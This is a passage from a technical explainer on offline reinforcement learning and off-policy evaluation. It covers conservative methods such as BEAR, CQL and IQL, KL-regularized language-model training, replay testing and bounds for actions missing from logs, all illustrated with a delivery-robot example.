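At each of the robot's choices, the penalty is 0.04 for policy A, 2.3 for policy B and infinite for policy C, because policy C can pick "override" and the baseline never does. The penalty therefore rules out actions the baseline never picks, and it also discourages large changes in the probabilities of the other actions.

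For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common method, TD3+BC, maximizes the estimated value of the new action minus its squared distance from the logged one. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, show that this distance penalty is equivalent to keeping the new action close to the average logged action in each state. That average may be an action nobody took. For example, if half the logged trips pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers into the obstacle.

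Staying close to a poor baseline also limits improvement. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues point out that if the baseline chooses almost at random, a policy that has to match its probabilities will also choose almost at random, even when the data could support a much better policy. Their method, BEAR, instead restricts only which actions a policy may use. In its idealized form, it forbids actions whose baseline probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$ and lets the policy choose freely among the rest.

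A threshold of 0.05 forbids policy C but allows policy B without penalty, because B always picks "fast", which the baseline picks with probability 0.1. The theory behind BEAR includes a coverage bound, but the bound grows as the baseline less often visits the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach. The baseline starts a trip with nine "fast" choices only once in a billion trips, so the bound is practically useless for policy B. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues' method for rare states would exclude B's later choices, because it assigns the lowest possible value to any state-action pair that is too rare in the log.

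BEAR limits a statistical distance between actions sampled from the new policy and logged actions. It does this without the behavior policy's probabilities, so it enforces the threshold only approximately. In tests by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, BEAR did better than BCQ when the behavior policy was mediocre, the case where a looser restriction should help most.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

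Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the regression that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favors and pushes up those of logged actions. In each logged state, the added term is

$$\alpha\left(\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right),$$

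where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the program can store a separate value for each pair and $y(s,a)$ is the ordinary target, the best fit is

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

For policy A and $\alpha = 0.01$, this lowers the value of "fast" by 0.01 and raises the value of "normal" by about 0.001. The average over A's choices falls by 0.001 per choice, or 0.011 over a trip. For policy B, the average over its choices falls by 0.09 per choice, or 0.9 over a trip. CQL does not rule out B, but gives it such a low value that the program would be very unlikely to choose it.

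The formula divides by zero for "override". The program can always reduce its error by lowering that action's value further, and in a neural network the value stops falling only because it is linked to the values of other actions. The low value keeps the robot from choosing "override", but the theorem behind CQL doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the log contains every action the policy uses.

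When that assumption holds and $\alpha$ is large enough, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimated values of single actions can still be too high, especially for actions the baseline often takes. Because the theorem uses one $\alpha$ for all states, $\alpha$ has to be large enough for the state with the fewest examples, which makes the estimates for other states lower than necessary.

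### Learning only from logged actions

A program can also avoid estimating the value of unlogged actions. In ordinary fitted Q evaluation of the baseline, the target uses the next action in the log. This is safe but gives only the baseline's value. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to estimate the value of better actions from the same data.

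Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the average over logged actions with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high values. The expectile $m$ at level $\tau$ minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to the data, with weight $\tau$ on values above $m$ and $1-\tau$ on values below it. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value in the data.

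Suppose in some state "normal" has a value of 0.95 and "fast" 0.99, and the baseline picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.954. The expectile is 0.970 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.987 at $\tau = 0.99$. When the best action is rarer, $\tau$ has to be higher for the expectile to get close to that action's value, and the estimate depends more on a few examples.

A high value in the log can also come from luck. IQL therefore uses one network to estimate $V(s)$ as an expectile over the logged actions, and another to estimate $Q(s,a)$ as an ordinary average over what followed each action. A single lucky trip then doesn't make its actions look good, as long as the second network has enough similar trips to average over.

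The last step turns the estimates into a policy by imitating the log, weighting each logged action by $\exp(\lambda(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. In the example with $\tau = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 100$, the weight is 7.4 for "fast" and 0.14 for "normal", which raises the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.86. The log has no example of "override" to weight. With continuous actions, a network that imitates logged actions can still produce an action that lies between them.

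| Approach | Policy B (always "fast") | "Override" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from the baseline's probabilities | Allowed at a high cost | Infinite cost |
| Restriction to actions above a probability threshold (BEAR) | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Lowered values (CQL) | Allowed, with a much lower value | Value falls without limit in the ideal case |
| Logged actions only (IQL) | Allowed if "fast" looks better at each choice | No example to imitate |

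All four keep the robot from switching off its emergency stop, but none rules out policy B outright, because they evaluate actions one choice at a time and the log's lack of evidence about B is visible only over whole trips.

### One improvement step or several

The simplest approach estimates the value of the behavior policy and improves on that policy once. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney et al., 2021) compares this with methods that repeatedly alternate between evaluating the latest policy and improving it. In those methods, the logged data become less relevant to each evaluation as the policy moves away from the behavior policy, and repeated improvement keeps favoring actions whose values are overestimated.

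Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three algorithms on D4RL, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. One took a single improvement step, one took several steps and completed the training for each, and one alternated continuously between small updates. All three used the same kind of KL penalty. On data from a medium-quality policy for Hopper, one step scored 83, several complete steps 53, and continuous alternation 54. On data from a random policy for a running robot, continuous alternation did better, scoring 16 against 7 for one step. The researchers therefore recommend a single step when the baseline is fairly good but its data are narrow, as with the delivery robot, and more steps when the dataset is large and varied.

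A single improvement step can fail when the solution requires combining parts of different trajectories. Suppose one logged trip shows a good route from the depot to a bridge, and another shows a good route from the bridge to the customer. To combine them, the program has to pass the value of the second route back to the first. If the baseline usually takes a bad route after the bridge, its value estimate understates how useful it is to reach the bridge. Kostrikov and colleagues found that one-step methods did very poorly on maze tasks of this kind, while IQL did well.

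Choi and colleagues tried a compromise that trains a sequence of policies, each kept close to the previous one, with only the first tied to the log. They tested three levels of total improvement strength on nine D4RL tasks. One step averaged 67 at weak strength, 42 at intermediate and 19 at high, while four steps averaged 69, 80 and 41. Using four steps thus made the method less sensitive to a badly chosen strength and raised the best average from 67 to 80.

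It is less clear that the benefit came from tying each policy to its predecessor. When Choi and colleagues tied all the later policies to the first one instead, the average barely changed, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Dividing the improvement into four steps also makes the first step smaller, which may explain much of the benefit because the first policy supplies the targets for the value estimates.

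### How well the remedies work

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because of how the methods are tuned. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that many papers tune their settings by running the trained policies in the real environment, often without reporting how many times. There is little need for batch learning where such runs are possible. The paper proposes counting every trial run when evaluating a method, and finds that no existing method does well on all datasets. It also cites earlier work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who varied the number of trial runs and concluded that plain imitation beat the other methods.

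Comparisons using default settings are a fairer guide for someone who can't run trials. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), IQL was generally more robust than CQL and TD3+BC when all three ran with default settings. This was a side experiment in a study of learning across related tasks, and the paper suggests that tuning each method would improve its results.

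Some researchers now question whether explicit pessimism is needed. Ni and colleagues train a hundred models of the environment on the log, then train a policy in simulations from those models without penalizing unfamiliar actions. The policy chooses actions based on the history so far and can adapt after deployment. A simulated run ends when the models' predictions differ from one another more than they do anywhere in the log.

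Long practice runs partly replace the penalty. The return estimated from a short run depends heavily on the estimated value of its last state, which is where overestimates enter. After 200 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, that value is discounted to 13 percent of its size, and the rest of the estimate comes from predicted rewards. The method's runs often lasted hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened them, overestimation caused scores on many datasets to fall to almost zero.

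Over 12 standard D4RL datasets, the method averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. It was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, the kind a cautious baseline produces, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. On one of these, adding a small penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset in the real environment. Their case against pessimism is therefore strongest where the log is poor and the new policy can safely experiment. The delivery company's log is not poor, and its new policy cannot safely experiment.

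Another objection to pessimism is that it can penalize equivalent actions unequally. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) studies problems with symmetries, such as a street and its mirror image. If the robot's log contains many left turns and few right turns, a penalty based on counts makes right turns look worse, although the same driving rule fits both. The paper proves that in such problems even a very large penalty can be harmless if it respects the symmetry, and that a mild penalty that violates the symmetry can do much more harm. Adding mirrored copies of the logged trips would make the counts equal, but this requires knowing that the symmetry holds, which it doesn't in a city where cars drive on one side of the road.

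Pessimism is still justified in theory because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, it removes the need for data that cover every policy.

### Language models and their reference model

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory. Developers usually start from an existing model, called the reference model, and train it to write responses that receive a higher reward. If the reference model also wrote the logged responses, it is the behavior policy, and developers know its probabilities exactly.

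Training usually includes a KL penalty with strength $\beta$. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the new model $\pi$ should maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

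Solving the first equation for the reward and substituting it into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the reward is finite, this factor is positive and finite, so the new model can write exactly the responses that the reference model could.

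This sounds like a strong restriction, but in principle the reference model can write almost anything. Its last layer gives every token a probability above zero, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling. Support is therefore nearly complete, and says little about what a log contains. If one kind of response has a probability of one in a million, the expected number among 10,000 samples is 0.01, and there is a 99 percent chance that none appears. (Any particular response of 20 tokens with probability one half each is about that rare, so what matters is how often a log contains responses of the relevant kind.)

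The formula can still make such a response common. Suppose the response has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula multiplies the response's odds by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, which raises its probability to about 2 percent. With $\beta = 0.05$, the probability rises to more than 99 percent. These increases are correct if the reward is correct. But if no such response was in the log, the reward is a model's extrapolation, and an overestimate of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the response's odds by 148.

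Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, extend the analysis to multi-step problems, where the Q-function replaces the reward. They note that the best policy's concentrability coefficient is automatically finite if the reference policy produced the log. If a different policy produced it, that policy must be able to take every action that the reference policy might take in the states the best policy visits. A developer who trains one model on another's conversations therefore has to check coverage separately.

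The KL penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed. For problems with finitely many states, Hao and colleagues proved that halving the permitted shortfall, with the penalty included, requires about twice as much data, compared with four times in the usual results. Without pessimism, their bound also contains a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{47}$ for ten steps and $\beta = 1$. Adding pessimism removes that factor, so it can still help even though the KL penalty already keeps the policy within the reference's support.

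### Training on recorded preferences

Developers often have only a log in which people chose the better of two responses, with no numerical rewards. One method trains a reward model on these choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs.

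Song and co-authors proved in 2024 that DPO needs the log to cover all the responses a model might write. Training with a reward model can work if the log covers only responses from models close to the reference, because this method samples new responses during training and measures how far the language model has moved from the reference.

Suppose there are three possible responses and the log compares only the first two. DPO's error depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore fits the log as well as one that gives them 0.012, 0.006 and 0.982, but the second model nearly always writes the third response, which nobody has judged. A KL penalty calculated on the model's own samples would detect this.

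Sampling new responses from a language model is safe, unlike trying new actions on a robot, but it doesn't add human judgments to the log. The reward model still has to extrapolate when it scores responses unlike those in the log.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Training models to solve mathematical and programming problems, where a program can check each answer, also shows how much the coverage of the starting model (usually called the base model) matters. This training isn't batch learning, because the model keeps generating new solutions.

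The usual test gives a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. A model that succeeds with probability 0.01 per attempt solves the problem within 256 attempts about 92 percent of the time. Yue and co-authors reported in 2025 that trained models solved more problems than their base models with one or a few attempts, but fewer with many. They concluded that the training they studied mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, and that the trained model loses some others.

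Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion later that year with a method called ProRL. They trained for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and their model solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. They also periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. By the formula above, two complete rounds with the same reward and $\beta$ multiply the original probabilities by $e^{2r/\beta}$, so repeated rounds can make very rare solutions common without leaving the original support.

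The two findings are compatible, since they concern different training and tasks. Whether a base model "cannot solve" a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. If it fails 1,000 times, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Training with new samples can build on a success that appears once in several thousand attempts. A fixed log of 1,000 failed attempts gives a learner nothing to build on, unless it can combine correct steps from different attempts.

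### Replaying logged conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on conversations that users had with its predecessor. The developer removes one of the old model's replies, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the new reply for problems. OpenAI calls these tests production evaluations. The prompts are realistic and the developer can judge the new replies directly, so the test can reveal behavior that the old model never showed. The equivalent for the robot would be to give policy C every logged situation and see what it chooses, which would quickly reveal that it picks "override" in one choice out of twenty.

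The test still takes its states from the old model. If $g(s,a)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, replaying each of the $H$ replies in a conversation estimates

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,g(s,a)\right],$$

but the number of harmful replies after release depends on $d_h^{\text{new}}$, the states that the new model's own conversations reach. The two agree for the first reply if users open their conversations in the same way. After that, they can drift apart.

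Suppose that at each turn the new model has a 10 percent chance of replying in a way the old model never would, for example by agreeing to a plan the old model always questioned. By the tenth reply, only $0.9^9 \approx 39$ percent of its conversations still have a history the old model could have produced, and the replay contains none of the others. The replay can show that the new model agrees too easily, but not what the user asks for next or how the model responds after agreeing several times. It also misses requests that users didn't make because they knew the old model couldn't handle them.

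Logging more conversations with the old model doesn't fill this gap. A developer can reach new states by continuing each conversation with a simulated user, but the results depend on how realistically that user responds. The problem is harder when the model also uses tools, because replaying a tool call requires knowing what the tool would have returned.

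## What to do where the baseline never acted

The robot's log can't show how safe policy C is, because the baseline never picked "override". If the delivery company can't collect any other data, it can change policy C, make an assumption about "override", or work with a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

### Four remedies without new data

Sachdeva and colleagues compared four remedies in problems that involve only a single decision. The table shows how they apply to whole trips under policy C, assuming that none of the 10,000 logged trips had an accident.

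| Remedy | Policy evaluated | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid unsupported actions | "normal" 0.895, "fast" 0.105 | About 1 |
| Assume the worst reward for them | Policy C | 0.60 |
| Predict their reward by regression | Policy C | About 1 |
| Cap them at 1 trip in 1,000 | "override" at most 0.0001 per choice | At least 0.999 |

The company can forbid unsupported actions by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities. Policy C then becomes almost the same as the baseline. SPIBB also rules out such actions. The company can use the log to evaluate the new policy, but it gives up any benefit "override" might have had.

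The loss in performance can be large when the log omits useful actions. In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, Li (2026) simulated office tasks, such as closing support tickets, in which a program chose among eleven tools. One learning method scored 0.51 when the log covered all the tools, but only 0.36 when the logging policy never tried three useful ones. Hand-written rules that could still use those three tools scored 0.50.

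Assuming the worst reward leaves policy C unchanged but counts every trip with an "override" as an accident. A learner that uses these values will usually avoid "override", though the action isn't strictly forbidden. Regression instead predicts the missing reward, and if the log contains no accidents, it predicts that "override" succeeds too.

A cap allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability to $\kappa$. If the company permits an "override" on at most one trip in 1,000, the policy can pick it with probability about 0.0001 at each choice. At worst, this adds one accident per 1,000 trips.

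Without such a limit, a learner that picks the policy with the highest weighted estimate can choose a bad policy, even with unlimited data. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes actions the baseline never takes 60 percent of the time and earns −1 for each. The weighted estimate leaves out this loss of 0.6, so both policies appear to be worth −0.1.

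A learner can enforce the cap through the mean weight, which equals one minus the support divergence $D$ on average. In practice, Sachdeva and colleagues add a constant $k$ to every logged reward. If $w$ is the importance weight, the learner then maximizes an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(r+k)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wr] - k\,D + k.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so adding $k$ has the same effect as giving unsupported actions a reward of $-k$. When $-k$ is the lowest possible reward, this is the same as assuming the worst reward for those actions. A cap lets the user choose a milder value.

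### Tests on photographs and credit-card data

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on a set of credit-card transactions. In the photo task, a policy picks a category for each picture and earns a reward of 1 if the category is correct and 0 otherwise. For the credit-card task, they discarded the fraud labels and used 20 of the 28 numbers describing each transaction as the state and the other eight as the rewards of eight possible actions.

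They trained a logging policy for each task and set every action probability below 0.01 to zero. They could leave more actions without support by making the policy less random.

The cap worked well on both tasks. It produced policies that classified 88.4 percent of new photographs correctly when 43 percent of actions were unsupported, and 84.7 percent when 81 percent were unsupported. The trained logging policy was right only 57 percent of the time.

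Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because this often removed the best action. Plain weighting did worse as support shrank, and it failed badly when the researchers shifted the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], which made 0 the best possible reward. A doubly robust method did about as well as the cap until the researchers withheld some input features from its reward model. Training with the cap doesn't require a reward model.

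Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the cap for practical use, but their tests differ from the robot's problem in two ways. A category with no support for one photograph has support for others, so a neural network can learn about it from similar pictures, while "override" has no support in any state. Choosing a wrong category also loses only one unit of reward, but a wrong guess about the emergency stop can injure someone.

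The choice of $k$ raises the same difficulty. One method in the paper estimates the value of a policy that takes the rarest supported actions, then uses that estimate as the value of unsupported actions. The robot's rarest supported action is "fast" at every choice. The method would therefore treat driving without an emergency stop and driving fast as equally safe.

### Worst-case bounds

A range of values requires weaker assumptions than a single estimate. Suppose the total reward of any trip lies between $l$ and $u$, and let $D$ now be the probability that a trip under the target policy contains at least one unsupported action. The weighted average covers the other trips, so

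$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wR] + l\,D \;\le\; V^\pi \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wR] + u\,D.$$

For policy C, $D \approx 0.40$. If trips without an "override" never end in an accident, the weighted average is 0.60 and the value lies between 0.60 and 1.00. Both ends are possible because the two cities in the earlier example have these values. The width of the range is $(u-l)D = 0.40$, and a longer log would not reduce it.

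Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, trace such bounds to work by Charles Manski in 1990. The range is too wide to approve policy C, but a wide range can be enough to reject a policy. If only half of C's trips without an "override" ended well, the weighted average would be 0.30 and C's value could be at most 0.70, far below the baseline's.

### Narrowing the bounds with smoothness

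An action often lacks support only in some states, and its results in similar states can narrow the range of its possible values. Suppose a company recorded street crowding on a scale from 0 to 1, and its remote operator chose to drive "fast" only when crowding was 0.5 or lower. At 0.5, 98 percent of the "fast" choices passed without a near miss. A new policy would also choose "fast" at 0.7.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the average reward of "fast" in state $x$, and $d(x,x')$ the distance between two states. Khan and colleagues assume that the average reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

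$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')| \le L\,d(x,x').$$

With $L = 0.2$, the success rate at a crowding of 0.7 is at least $0.98 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.94$. With $L = 5$, the formula gives −0.02, which is no better than the worst-case bound of 0.

In general, each supported state $x'$ gives a lower limit of $\mu(x') - L\,d(x,x')$ and an upper limit of $\mu(x') + L\,d(x,x')$. The analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Unsupported states can't tighten these limits for one another, because a path through a second unsupported state is never shorter than the direct distance to a supported one. The analyst can therefore compute the limits by comparing pairs of records, without solving a large optimization problem.

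Khan and colleagues tried this on data from 2009 visits to Yahoo's front page. Yahoo had chosen the featured articles at random, which let the researchers check their results. They simulated a log in which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only the more promising articles, and then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer users. Between 4.3 and 16.8 percent of visits lacked support. With $L = 1$, the ranges were 73.5 to 91.5 percent narrower than the worst-case ranges. Regression alone overestimated the policies' values.

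$L$ is hard to choose. The log can show that a value is too small, if the estimated rewards already change faster than that between supported states. But it can't show that a value is large enough, because rewards may change faster in the unsupported states. For example, "fast" could be harmless up to a crowding of 0.6 and dangerous above it. In a second test, on data about yeast proteins, the log showed that $L = 1$ was too small once it had enough records. With $L = 3$ and 10,000 records, 97 percent of the ranges contained the true value to within 0.01, compared with 99 percent of the worst-case ranges.

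Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision. In the Yahoo data, one policy was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5 percent as long as $L$ was at most 0.5. Someone who knows the application can judge whether that limit on $L$ is plausible.

Assuming smoothness across states can't narrow the range for "override", because the log doesn't contain that action in any state. The company would have to assume that "override" resembles some other action, and the log contains no evidence of that.

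*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous treatments, such as a 20 percent cut in everyone's exposure to several pesticides. People's exposures tend to rise and fall together, so a policy that changes only some of them soon produces combinations that nobody in the data has. For each such combination, the method uses a well-supported one nearby and allows an error of $L$ times the distance between them. It also provides confidence intervals, which Khan and colleagues had left as an open problem. In data on mothers' blood pressure, standard methods suggested that some exposure changes were protective, but the data no longer supported this conclusion once the analysis allowed even modest variation in outcomes outside the well-supported region.

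A model of how the system works can also narrow the range. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, asks what would happen to patients' weight if they stopped taking a weight-loss drug after six months. Patients who have lost a lot of weight without side effects almost never stop then. For them, the data alone cannot narrow the answer beyond the range of possible outcomes.

Cao adds a model of the body's energy balance and allows the truth to differ from it by at most $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero means trusting the model completely, and the bounds widen toward the worst case as $\epsilon$ grows. In simulations, the exact model was always inconsistent with the data, but the bounds contained the true value for every $\epsilon$ consistent with the data. A model of the robot's braking distance could serve the same purpose for "override" if engineers can say how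 wrong it might be.

### Differences between policies

Sometimes the company only needs to know which of two policies is better. Suppose it compares policy C with a policy D that picks "normal" with probability 0.75, "fast" with 0.20 and "override" with 0.05. If each trip had only one choice, the unknown result of "override" would add the same amount to both policies' values and cancel out of the difference. That difference would be 0.10 times the gap between the success rates of "fast" and "normal", which the company can estimate from the log.

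Li states the general condition for a single decision. If $q(s,a)$ is the average reward, the difference between policies $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\sum_a\left[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\right]q(s,a).$$

The log identifies this difference exactly when the two policies give every unsupported action the same probability. Otherwise, the range of possible differences has a width of

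$$(u-l)\;\mathbb{E}_s\sum_{a\ \text{unsupported}}\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\right|.$$

This doesn't help compare policy C with the baseline that produced the log, because the baseline never picks "override", so nothing cancels. The result is useful for comparing two new candidates, or when the system now in use differs from the one that produced the log.

Li tested the idea on 1,930 tasks from a public benchmark in which a program must call the right software function for a request, or call none if none fits. A correct call earned 1, a wrong call −1 and no call 0. In one experiment, Li created logs in which about a quarter of the options had no support and compared a trained selector with a simple text-matching rule. In all five runs, the logs were insufficient to identify the value of either policy.

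| Version of the trained selector | Runs in which the difference was identified | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.1315 |
| Makes no call where support is missing | 0 of 5 | 0.2111 |
| Falls back on the text-matching rule | 5 of 5 | 0.0000 |

The version with the fallback differs from the text-matching rule only where both choices have support. Making no call widened the range because it added disagreements wherever the rule used an unsupported function. The fallback keeps any risk the rule already has.

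Even when the width is zero, a small sample leaves uncertainty. The test sets contained only 57 to 132 tasks, and the lower confidence bound on the improvement was not above zero in any of the study's 15 runs on the benchmark. Li could therefore say what could be learned from the logs with enough data, but could not certify that any new selector was better.

The argument becomes harder over several steps, because an early choice changes every later state. Li warns that copying the final result of a task onto each of its steps doesn't solve this problem. For whole trajectories, the difference is

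$$V^\pi - V^{\pi_0} = \sum_\tau\left[p_\pi(\tau)-p_{\pi_0}(\tau)\right]R(\tau),$$

so the unknown results cancel only if both policies produce every unsupported trajectory with the same probability. Policies C and D pick "override" equally often, but they surround it with different numbers of "fast" choices. Over ten choices, the log leaves a range about 0.28 wide for the difference between them. This is still better than bounding each value separately, which would give a range 0.80 wide.

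Everything would cancel if, for example, the two policies used "override" only at the first choice, with equal probability, and then drove the same way for the rest of those trips. They could still differ on all other trips.

### How much to experiment

If none of this settles the question, the company needs new data. It can keep the baseline for most trips and use another policy for a small share $\varepsilon$ of them. If the other policy has value $V_e$, the average loss is $\varepsilon(V^{\pi_b}-V_e)$. To keep it below a margin $\zeta$, the company needs

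$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{V^{\pi_b}-V_e}.$$

Nobody knows $V_e$ yet, so the company has to use a lower bound for it. Suppose the baseline has almost no accidents, tests on a closed track show that policy B has an accident on at most 10 percent of trips, and the margin is 0.001. The company can then use policy B for 1 percent of trips. A batch of 10,000 trips would include 100 under policy B, each with ten "fast" choices. If all 100 ended without an accident, the company could be 95 percent confident that B's accident rate is below 3 percent.

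The robot picks a policy once per trip because adding randomness to each choice would almost never produce a trip with ten "fast" choices. Even if the probability of "fast" rose from 0.10 to 0.20 at every choice, the expected number of such trips would be only 0.001 per 10,000.

The company has no lower limit for "override" except 0, so it could try a policy that uses it on only 10 trips in 10,000. Even if all ten ended well, the accident rate with "override" could still be as high as 26 percent. To lower this bound to 1 percent, the company would need about 300 such trips without an accident, and therefore about 300,000 trips in total. The limit on average performance would permit every "override" trip to end in an accident. This may be acceptable when a failure is an ignored recommendation, but not when it means hitting a pedestrian.

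Researchers have studied how to limit the reward lost to exploration in single decisions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a 2022 design by Wan, Kveton and Song that aims to compare new policies with the baseline as precisely as possible while keeping the logging policy's average reward above a fixed share of the baseline's. Also in 2022, Zhu and Kveton showed that mixing in uniformly random actions is not the best way to explore. Their design raises the rarest actions to a common probability, but it is meant for training new policies rather than evaluating them.

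Another approach is to experiment only with the actions the log lacks. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) estimate the rewards of well-covered actions from the log and try only the others. In their model, each action has its own linear reward formula, so data on one action can't be used to estimate the reward of another. If the log is sufficient to estimate the rewards of $L$ of the $K$ actions accurately, the loss from $T'$ new trials grows in proportion to $\sqrt{(K-L)T'}$.

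But this method always picks the action whose reward could be highest, given the data. The robot would try "override" early because nobody knows how dangerous it is. The method is therefore unsuitable where a single trial can do serious harm.

### Designing the next log

Douglas and colleagues work out which logging policy gives the most precise weighted estimate for a single decision with a reward of 0 or 1. If $\mu(a)$ is the success rate of action $a$ in a given state, the variance of the estimate from $N$ records is

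$$\frac1N\left[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\,\mu(a)-\Big(\sum_a\pi(a)\,\mu(a)\Big)^2\right].$$

The best design depends on what the designer knows in advance. Where something is unknown, the table lists the policy with the smallest worst-case error among those that give a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take.

| Known in advance | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All actions equally often |
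| The success rates | Successful actions more often |
| The target policy | The target policy itself |
| Both | In proportion to $\pi(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}$ |

If the company plans to evaluate several candidates with known success rates, it can replace $\pi(a)$ in the last row with the square root of the average of $\pi(a)^2$ over the candidates.

Uniform logging is best when the designer knows nothing, because the target policy might always take the action that is rarest in the log. Giving every action the same probability makes the rarest one as common as possible. The worst-case result for long trajectories favored uniform logging for a similar reason.

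A designer who can roughly predict which actions are good can collect far fewer records than uniform logging needs. In one simulation by Douglas and colleagues, there were 10,000 possible recommendations, and the target policy chose evenly among the ten best for each user. A log that chose evenly among the ten that a rough prediction ranked highest needed only 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniform records. Uniform logging picks one of the target's ten actions once in 1,000 records on average, so only about 100 of the 100,000 records were useful.

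This doesn't contradict the result on uniform logging, because the designer knew that the target would favor recommendations with high rewards. If the target had chosen items outside the logged ten, the smaller log would have contained no information about it.

Leaving out some actions can make estimates more accurate. In a larger simulation, the target chose evenly among the best 200 of 100,000 items. With 1,000 records, the best simple design chose evenly among the 181 items with the highest predicted rewards. Its mean squared error was about one fiftieth that of the best design using softmax, a common method that gives every item some probability. However, the error from omitted actions doesn't shrink as the log grows, and Douglas and colleagues found that including more items was better for larger logs.

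Inaccurate predictions can also make a design worse than uniform logging. Douglas and colleagues therefore move each predicted reward toward the average for its state. If the predictions' errors vary as much as the true rewards do, each prediction moves halfway to that average.

They also prove that the best log for evaluating a known target policy, when success rates are known, earns at least as much reward as running the target. Whether this makes collecting the log safe depends on what the reward counts. Suppose each trip involves one choice between "normal", with an accident risk of 1 in 10,000, and "fast", with a risk of 9 in 10,000. If each successful trip counts as 1, the best log for evaluating policy A is almost identical to one collected by running policy A.

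To estimate the accident rate directly, the company would count an accident as 1. By the same formula, the best logging policy would then choose the dangerous action, "fast," 43 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Compared with running policy A, this would reduce the variance by about 25 percent but cause about 70 percent more accidents while the company collects the data.

### Combining the old log with the new one

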